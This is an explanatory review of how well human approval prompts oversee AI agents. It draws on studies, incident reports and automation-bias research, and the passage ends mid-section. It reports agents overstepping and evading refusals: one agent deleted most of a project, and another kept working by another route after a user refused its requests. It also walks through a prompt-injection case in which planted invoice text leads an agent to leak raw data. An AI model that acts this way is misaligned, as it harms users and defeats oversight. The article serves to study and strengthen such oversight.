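# Human approval of AI agent actions: does it work when the system influences the checker?

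## What is a person asked to do when an AI agent needs approval?

Human approval of AI agent actions is a safeguard that requires software to get a person's permission before it takes a step with real consequences. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. A large language model turns the user's goal into a plan, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. The steps can include sending messages, moving money, running commands or deleting files, and some can't be undone. Developers have therefore made many agents stop before certain actions and ask the user for a yes or no. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found such prompts in four: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork,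 and OpenAI's ChatGPT in its chat mode and desktop agent Codex. In the fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way for users to set permissions for that browser.

### One request, from instruction to execution

A user asks an agent to reconcile a batch of supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent opens the invoices and their accompanying notes, one of which contains text that an attacker planted to steer the agent, a technique called prompt injection. The text causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. When the agent is about to email the file, its software pauses and displays an approval prompt, which asks a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. The prompt lists the tool (email), the recipient (the auditor) and the attachment (report.csv).

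Nothing on the screen looks wrong, because the user has permitted email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The user clicks yes, the software passes the command to the mail service, and the raw rows leave the company. The email is forbidden because of the attachment's history and a restriction that the user stated at the start, which the prompt does not repeat. The example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Participants in that study approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw only a conventional prompt.

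That click combines two jobs, execution and verification. Execution is doing the action, and verification is deciding, before or after it is done, whether it is the right one. In the invoice case, the right tool delivered the named file to the named address, so execution succeeded, but verification failed. Passi and Singh (2026) make the same distinction in *The Oversight Fallacy*. They write that a check on an agent has to cover the model's choice of action as well as the working of the tools, because a user who hands an agent a goal also hands over discretion, the judgment about how to reach it.

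The checker is whoever verifies, and a human checker who can allow or refuse an action is also the approver. The approver's click is the visible part of a sign-off procedure, which covers who decides, when, on what evidence, and with how much time and authority. For instance, someone has to decide which actions trigger an approval prompt. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific workflows, gives one such policy. By default, the agent may read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Submitting a workflow always requires confirmation, and so does writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because the agent could otherwise change its own configuration, and with it its permissions, without asking.

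The procedure must also ensure that the action that runs is the one the person saw. Approving sending report.csv to the auditor does little good if the attachment can change after the click. The approval system that Hossain and colleagues built ties each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient on the screen, and repeats the check if any of them changes.

### The maker and the checker

Accountants and bankers have an old rule that whoever prepares a transaction of this kind may not approve it. They call it maker and checker, or the four eyes principle. According to ACT Wiki's *Four eyes*, a reference page with ties to the Association of Corporate Treasurers, no employee should be able both to commit fraud or errors and to hide them. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* adds that the second person must be independent and competent. At a cash desk, for example, Michigan Tech's *Key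 Internal Control Activities* recommends that one employee take in the money, another prepare the bank deposit and a third reconcile the two.

The rule guards against both error and abuse, which the checker has to detect in different ways. An attentive colleague can find a mistyped amount because the person who typed it has no reason to hide it, but people who commit fraud try to make it look legitimate. OpenStax's *Define and Explain Internal Controls and Their Purpose within an Organization* describes a bank employee named Currier, who allegedly opened 61 fraudulent loans in the names of real and invented people and took about $6.2 million. He got around the separation of duties and created false documents to support the loans. A colleague who had countersigned those loans based only on his documents would have added little protection. To catch abuse, the second person needs evidence that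 the first person did not prepare.

An AI agent can present both problems. It may misread an instruction, which is error, or an outsider may steer it through planted text, as in the invoice case, which is abuse. In the second case, no one inside the company commits the abuse and the agent has no motive to conceal anything, yet its request still leaves out the fact the approver needs.

Formal compliance with the rule is easy to show. The Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller's *Fraud Awareness Spotlight* treats the requirement as met once records show that at least two people took part in a transaction. That test is reasonable for an auditor who has to check thousands of transactions, but it doesn't show whether the second person looked at anything. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented teaching case in which even participation is in doubt. A firm states that "a person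 approves every external email", but its policy covers only external emails with attachments, which must fall within a grant that a person approved before the email is sent. The auditor compares the agent's own log with the log of grants and with the record of the mail gateway, through which every external email has to pass. The gateway delivered one email for which the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's chat window but names no grant.

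Software designers have applied the maker-checker rule to agents. On the code-hosting site GitHub, according to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a coding agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request (a proposed change to a program), and by default the automated workflows that the change would trigger wait until a user with write access clicks a button. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with built-in verification, requires the verdict to come from a component other than the one that produced the work, and to be binding, so that the agent cannot treat it as advice. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) also calls for separating the producer from the approver, but it ranks the human checkpoint lowest of five levels of verification, below automated tests and a second model's judgment, and labels it supervision, not a check. Whether a human click deserves that rank has to be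 measured.

### What counts as effective approval

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By either definition, the presence of a person doesn't show that oversight is effective. For approvals, two rates measure the outcome. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that the checker refuses; those the checker lets through are unsafe approvals. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate actions that the checker refuses.

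The catch rate and the approval rate for legitimate requests are each misleading alone. An approver who refuses every request has a catch rate of 100%, but the agent does no work. Hossain and colleagues therefore report people's approvals of both legitimate and unsafe requests, because a new interface could appear to improve safety merely by making people refuse more often. A test with only dangerous requests can't reveal this problem, since an approver who recognizes danger and one who refuses everything would both score well.

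Psychologists met this problem in studies of perception and memory and dealt with it through signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart from how readily the person gives one of the two answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for errors in the output of AI systems. Its standard measure of discrimination, in the vocabulary of approvals, is

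d' = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

where z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the curve below it. Thus z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of 0 means that the approver refuses dangerous and legitimate actions equally often, and higher values mean better discrimination.

Two hypothetical approvers, Anna and Ben, each see 100 dangerous and 100 legitimate requests. Anna refuses 80 dangerous requests and 10 legitimate ones, while Ben refuses 95 dangerous requests and 60 legitimate ones.

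| Approver | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Calculation | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 10% | 0.84 − (−1.28) | 2.12 |
| Ben | 95% | 60% | 1.64 − 0.25 | 1.39 |

Ben stops 15 more dangerous actions than Anna but also blocks 50 more legitimate ones. He has the higher catch rate, but his lower d' shows that he is clearly worse at telling the two kinds apart. d' can't be calculated directly for an approver who refuses everything, because z has no value at 0% or 100%. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the usual correction, which is to subtract half an item from a perfect score or add half an item to a score of zero. With 100 requests of each kind, both of this approver's rates become 99.5% and d' is 0, which is correct for someone who doesn't distinguish between them at all.

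In the same entry, a person with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d' of about 2.0, and so does a person with rates of 98% and 50%. Applied to approvals, the second person catches more bad actions but is no better at telling them from good ones. This person simply needs less evidence before refusing. A redesigned approval prompt that only makes people warier would move them from the first pair of rates to the second.

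The measure has limits. It assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve of equal width for both kinds of request. It counts a misaddressed lunch invitation and an emptied bank account as one error each, so a company might sensibly prefer Ben for its largest payments. It also doesn't account for how rare dangerous actions are. If one request in a thousand were dangerous and Anna's rates stayed the same, she would refuse about 125 legitimate actions for every dangerous one she stopped, which few offices would tolerate for long.

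### What a checker needs

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the system asks permission before consequential actions. Passi and Singh, who draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, object that a request for permission is useful only to someone who can judge it. They say that person must know the system, observe what it does, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time.

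In one laboratory case, the researchers gave an agent data on the movement of fruit flies and asked it to compare the flies' speed with a light on and with it off. The agent's figures fell within the accepted tolerance, so a check of the result alone would have passed them. The researchers had to go through the steps to see that the agent had used a single fly to stand in for the whole group, whose average happened to be close to that fly's speed. To object to that, a checker has to know how the laboratory computes such averages and what kind of shortcut an agent may take.

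How well a person can observe AI agents depends on how much there is to read as well as on what they can see. Passi and Singh cite a run of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The user could in principle see everything, but the agents exchanged 90 messages and the raw log came to 7,230 words.

Control means that a refusal has an effect. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default disregards what the checker does. They add that the checker must want to reduce the risk and have enough self-control to stay attentive and act on a decision, which a sufficiently dull job can make impossible.

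The person has to be asked for approval before the action takes effect. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message records consent too late. They reviewed 63 public papers and documents on agents. Only 6 gave clear information on where the checkpoints sit, while 37 were clear about monitoring and records of the agent's steps. The count covers only published material, so undisclosed controls may well exist.

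Some of these conditions are easier to meet than others. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done, and Passi and Singh report that builders of the systems they observed favour intervention over knowledge and observation. The approver is then responsible for an outcome they had little chance of preventing.

### How the agent can influence its checker

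Even a well-placed approver depends on the agent for much of what he or she knows about a request, and the agent's conduct shapes what the approver expects. Influence of this kind requires no intent to deceive. It can take five routes:

- What the system shows sets the limits of what the checker can notice, as when the invoice prompt displayed a file name without the origin of the file's contents.
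- The order in which the checker learns things can matter, because a person who meets the agent's conclusion before the evidence makes a primed check, one that begins from the verdict under test.
- The number of requests can wear the checker down, and Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people granted too many permissions when prompts overwhelmed them.
- A record of being right gives the checker good grounds to expect the next action to be right too, which feeds automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated system's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence) and can make a reliable agent harder to oversee than an unreliable one.
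- Persuasion becomes possible because, as Shi and DiFranzo note, the system that acted may also write the explanation and the statement of confidence that justify the action.

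## How often do human approvers stop a dangerous action?

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, and users accepted 93% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). As an alternative, the company built auto mode, in which a separate model, called an automated reviewer, allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for its individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a direct measurement of how often people refuse a dangerous command.

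### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment used only for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. The planted command was a seeded error, which is a harmless test item with a known fault, placed among real ones.

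The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the reviewer allowed. With this many sessions, chance could plausibly have moved the human figure by about two percentage points in either direction, which is too little to explain the 75-point gap.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat throughout the session, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognize. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall, but part of it may be because testers who had already answered 50 prompts were people who click quickly anyway. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose the moment of the switch at random, or how many testers saw the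 dangerous command that late.

### What the test leaves open

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to justify a change it was about to make. It also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since it reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about coding agents, agrees that an automated reviewer is better than constantly asking a person, but he points out that this one still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claims about prompt injection.

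The testers were paid to work in a disposable environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own work is at stake. Some of those who approved the command may have reasoned that nothing there mattered. This is plausible because 82.2% of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. It is also unclear how many of the testers write software for a living, since the announcement's text calls them "paid professional testers" and the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces, calls them "paid developers".

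Other features of the test probably made the task easier than real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more attentive, and the command was obviously dangerous. An approver who misses such a command would be unlikely to do better with the email in the invoice case, where the prompt contains nothing suspicious. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too low for developers protecting their own files from an obvious threat, and too high for dangerous requests that look harmless.

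A more serious gap concerns false refusals. Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands the testers and the reviewer stopped, but not how many legitimate requests either of them refused in the same sessions. Without that number nobody can calculate d', the measure of how well a checker tells the two kinds of request apart. Suppose that the testers refused 3% of legitimate prompts, which is the share of all prompts that users refuse in ordinary use of Claude Code. Then

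d' = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

which is poor but better than guessing. If they had refused 10% of legitimate prompts, d' would fall to 0.18, and their refusals would have had almost nothing to do with danger.

The same gap affects the reviewer, which may have caught so much only because it blocked a great deal. Another data set makes this unlikely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version had a false refusal rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions from the company's own employees. But those employees worked on different tasks, and the company has since changed the reviewer, so this rate and the reviewer's catch rate don't come from the same test.

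The study also measured what people do, which differs from what an attentive person could do. In March Anthropic conceded that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that run a live service) themselves. Neither statement conflicts with the test. A company that uses approval prompts relies on the attention its employees actually give them, and in this test people stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

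### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Careful users would approve such commands too, so the high rate is weak evidence of reflexive approval.

Two hypothetical users, Carla and David, each receive 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. Each refuses 300. Carla's refusals include all 10 dangerous requests, and David's include none. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but her catch rate is 100% and his is zero. In general,

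approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c)

where p is the share of requests that are dangerous, f the false refusal rate and c the catch rate. When one request in a thousand is dangerous, the difference between a perfect checker and one who misses everything changes the approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point. The rise from 93% to 97% between March and August is just as hard to read. Users may have become careless, or the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

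The company's comparison with plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code can present before starting a whole task, against 3% of individual permission requests. The same people evidently do say no when asked about the direction of their work. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions either, since they can reject a safe plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem, and nobody has counted how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

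Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python to run any program, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete a folder or send a file. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

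A catch rate applies only to actions that produce a prompt. If dangerous actions were spread evenly over all sessions, and users in the remaining three quarters of sessions caught 13.6% of them, approval would stop about 10% of all dangerous actions. The allow-rules would reduce that share further.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for damage in actual use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. Each session got two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file counted as 0, deleting rows from a production database as 7, and leaking a company's entire source code as 10.

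Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested. These percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session, because the sample contains only sessions already flagged as suspicious.

These users chose their own mode, and how they chose may account for some of the gap. In March Anthropic had told users that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice did their riskiest work under manual approval, so production-level harm would be more common there even if both safeguards worked equally well. The flags could also distort the comparison. If a block by the automated reviewer made a flag more likely, the auto mode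 group would include more sessions in which the reviewer had prevented the harm, which would lower the group's percentage. There could also be a bias in the opposite direction, because people who keep manual approval may be more cautious than average.

The company does not report the number of sessions or any check of the model's grades against human grades. The result agrees with the controlled test but is much weaker evidence, and it would not show on its own that manual approval causes more harm.

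### Approvals behind lost and leaked files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most came from the issue pages of software projects on GitHub. In 158 reports the harm had happened, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. The researchers attributed the causes to the model, the software around it, or the user who reviews its requests, and a report could have several causes.

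Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, requests went through automatically, typically because the user had turned on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. Six reports fall into both groups. On this evidence, approval most often fails because no one looks at the request.

Even a careful reader of the uninformative prompts would have had to guess how the commands would affect the disk. One prompt asked permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In another case, the user had asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a chain of shell commands that many users would struggle to read, and one of the options also approved later uses of the same editing command.

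Protective settings can also fail to stop a dangerous action, because users can switch them off. A user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 40% of the cases of harm or attack where Zhong and colleagues could determine whether recovery was possible, the loss could not be fully repaired, so checking afterwards would often have been too late.

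These counts can't give a catch rate, because users who refuse a dangerous command have no damage to report, so the collection leaves out successful refusals. It also overrepresents people who publish their accidents. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then an AI agent labelled all 290 and the researchers reviewed its output. They also propose their own file system as a remedy for the failures they describe. Still, their evidence is independent of Anthropic's experiment and covers 13 agent products.

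### What practitioners say they do

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The answers overlap, and some people look at only one part of a request, such as the file name.

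Most respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at requests they did not expect (63.6%). Most also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrative rights over the machine (56.1%). People who followed these rules would refuse most commands that are clearly dangerous, but the testers in Anthropic's study approved more than six in seven such commands.

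Self-report probably accounts for part of the contrast, although the two groups also differ and the practitioners had their own systems to protect. A rule about dangerous requests works only if the approver notices the danger, and someone who skims may miss it. A third of the respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but saw the same kinds of request again and again and eventually "stopped caring". Another said that if a task were due in three hours, they would read nothing and only test whether the result worked.

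Refusing a request may not prevent the outcome the person wanted to stop. One interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued working. Salerno and colleagues note that it may have found another permissible way to finish the task, as many agents do by design, but the interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals. The catch rate counts such refusals as successes even if the outcome still occurs.

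The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and nobody observed them at work. The percentages therefore show the range of habits more reliably than how common each habit is.

### Evidence from outside programming

In an update to its announcement dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic said that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, but that its data covers only Claude Code. Two smaller experiments tested approval in everyday and office tasks. Neither repeats the design with a single planted command, but both report refusals of safe actions as well as catches of dangerous ones.

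In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who do not work in the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. In the version that required approval for every action, 34 participants approved 96 of 238 oversteps (40.3%) and 94.1% of the necessary actions.

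The invoice case comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, which used email, cloud documents and procurement. The table compares the experiment's results for the conventional prompt with those of the other two studies.

| Study | Approvers and setting | Share of requests that were bad | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers, coding | One request per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
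| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers, office tasks | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry, everyday tasks | 39% | 59.7% | 5.9% |

The pooled rates give a d' of about 1.3 for the participants in Hossain and colleagues' study and about 1.8 for those in Yan's. Both groups could tell good requests from bad ones to a useful degree but still approved a large share of the bad ones.

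The catch rate in Yan's study depends a good deal on what the researcher counts as wrong. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not authorized but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action raises the catch rate to about 68%. By comparison, 12 participants let the agent read private messages, and only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

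The large difference from Anthropic's result probably comes from how the studies were set up, rather than from office workers and travellers being better approvers than programmers. In both smaller studies, judging requests was the participants' main task, and bad requests came up constantly. Participants spent a median of 16 seconds on a conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, and an average of about 8 seconds per action in Yan's. Anthropic's testers were busy coding when the one dangerous prompt interrupted them, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. Those conditions are closer to ordinary work, where an accounts clerk might see a single fraudulent payment among several months of correct ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend experiments that vary how often bad requests appear.

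## Why do people accept a machine's mistakes?

Pilots had to check a machine's work decades before users of AI agents did. By the 1990s, flight computers calculated fuel-efficient routes and diagnosed faults, and crews spent more time monitoring them. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation missed events or gave false information. They used the term "automation bias" for the mistakes pilots made when they relied on the machine's message instead of checking for themselves.

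These mistakes come in two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The user who emailed the raw invoice rows made an error of omission, since the prompt didn't mention the rows and the user didn't look for them. If the user had opened the attachment, seen the rows and still clicked yes because the agent had proposed the email, that would have been an error of commission. A fuller prompt might prevent the first error, but it would help less with the second, because the user would already have seen the evidence.

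Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes, though they may just have been more careful. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that confirmed the automation's message when no such cues had appeared. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions could give an equally unreliable account of what they checked, even if they are sincere.

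### An aid that was usually right

In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in an experiment with 80 students. Each student flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right, so they could settle any doubt by glancing at the instruments.

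The flights contained 100 events. On six of them the aid stayed silent, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 (41%). Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%), so the events were easy to notice for anyone who was watching. On another six, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

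The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it put the figure at about 81% on average. They followed the aid even though they underestimated it, so blind faith doesn't explain the result. In a second experiment, Skitka told one group that they must verify every instruction, and they still followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong ones. Students working for course credit had little at stake, and a wrong button press in a simulator harms nobody. But the errors of Mosier and colleagues' pilots show that the problem isn't confined to beginners.

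In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this work together with research on complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable machine too little. Their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people direct their attention. They found both effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice doesn't eliminate complacency and that instructions don't prevent automation bias.

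### Attention that goes elsewhere

Someone who approves an agent's actions usually has other work to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the user has to judge whether each step is safe while pursuing a goal with the agent's help. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mainly when a manual task competed with the automated one for the operator's attention. It makes sense to concentrate on the manual task if the machine seems to be handling the other one well.

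Skitka's results support only part of this account. Students with the aid watched the gauges and the map less closely, but they followed the target no better than students without it and didn't find the work any easier. A company therefore can't assume that employees who skim their approval prompts are putting the time to better use.

Looking at the evidence isn't always enough. Commission errors can arise because people never check the other information, because they see it and discount it, or because they look at it without taking it in. The last case is hard to audit, because a log can show that an employee opened the attachment before clicking yes, but not whether they noticed what was in it.

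### Trust that comes from a good record

Trust can reduce checking even when the person has nothing else to do. The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, even though they could have intervened. The column cites this as an example of misplaced trust in machines.

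In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often also followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task followed more wrong instructions, and this correlation was stronger (0.66). Both figures come from 39 students who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had done.

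A visible failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it. This should protect approvers, but only if they notice the failure. If a user approves an email that leaks data and nobody complains, the user will probably remember it as another time the agent was right. Undetected errors therefore make the agent seem more reliable, especially to people who check less carefully.

### Prompts that people stop seeing

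Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. It differs from trust because a habituated user may believe that the agent is unreliable and still click yes before reading the prompt. It also differs from fatigue, which rest relieves, because a familiar-looking prompt is still familiar the next morning.

Habituation to warnings can begin quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. The scans measured brain activity, not decisions, and someone who recognizes a warning at a glance may need less visual processing to understand it. Approval prompts are still vulnerable to the same effect because a dangerous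 command usually appears in the same box, with the same buttons, as the harmless ones before it.

In Anthropic's test, refusals fell over a session. Habituation could explain this, but fatigue and growing trust could explain it just as well. Mitchell and colleagues use the common term "approval fatigue" for users who stop paying close attention to what they approve, which covers all three causes. The cause matters because a break would relieve fatigue but would do little about habituation to a prompt that looks the same every time.

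### Dangers that are rare

People also miss things because they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

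Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, people mainly become more willing to answer "nothing there", while their ability to tell the two kinds of image apart changes much less. In signal detection terms, the catch rate and the false refusal rate fall together while d' stays about the same. Reading a shell command differs from finding a hammer in a picture, so the percentages may not carry over. But people checking commands probably make the same adjustment, since it is a sensible response to a long run of harmless cases.

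Suppose an approver receives 100 requests a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The expected number of dangerous requests per day is

100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1

which means one every ten working days on average. About 61% of five-day weeks would contain none at all (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61), and so would about one 20-day month in seven. If the approver caught 13.6% of them, the rate in Anthropic's test, he or she would stop one dangerous action every 74 working days. Between two such successes the approver would answer about 7,400 requests, and for nearly all of them yes would be the right answer.

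Bad requests were common in the two smaller approval studies, so their results don't reflect this effect. The participants might do considerably worse in a job where a bad request came up twice a month.

### What changed the checking of AI-extracted figures

*Bias in the Loop* by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) is the largest experiment on how people check an AI's output. Its 2,784 participants, recruited online, each saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, which let them choose which tables had errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

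They also varied three features of the task at random.

| Feature | The two versions | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
| Task design | Participants only flagged a wrong figure, or also had to enter the right one | With the extra step, people flagged fewer figures, right or wrong |
| Incentive | No bonus, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful effect |
| Quality of early suggestions | The first three figures were all right, or all wrong | No meaningful effect |

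The extra typing made people accept more wrong figures, the result stressed in the abstract of the *Harvard Data Science Review* version, but it also made them reject fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the typing and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra step seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them any worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Approval prompts also often make refusing more work than approving, since approving takes one click, while a user who refuses may have to explain the problem to the agent or do the task by hand.

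The first three figures had no effect, which seems to contradict the idea that trust grows with a good record, but three correct answers are a very short record, and a user of a coding agent may see thousands. The bonus may have failed because it was small and went to only one participant in ten. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying as hard as they could, in which case more money would not have helped.

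Their breakdown by type of error supports that suggestion. Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the reporting rules, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds). Many of the misses thus seem to come from not understanding the material, a problem shared by approvers who can't read a shell command, and greater vigilance alone would not fix it.

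People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. About a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Since the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, some other trait may explain the difference.

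Scepticism also had an unusual advantage here because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for someone who accepted everything. If only one figure in 1,000 were wrong, someone who rejected everything would be right 0.1% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an organization should pick its most sceptical employees to approve the actions of a reliable agent.

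### Wrong answers from language models

The participants in *Bias in the Loop* were asked to look for errors. In everyday use, people consult a language model because they want an answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied this situation in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants solved puzzles from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and a wrong answer to others.

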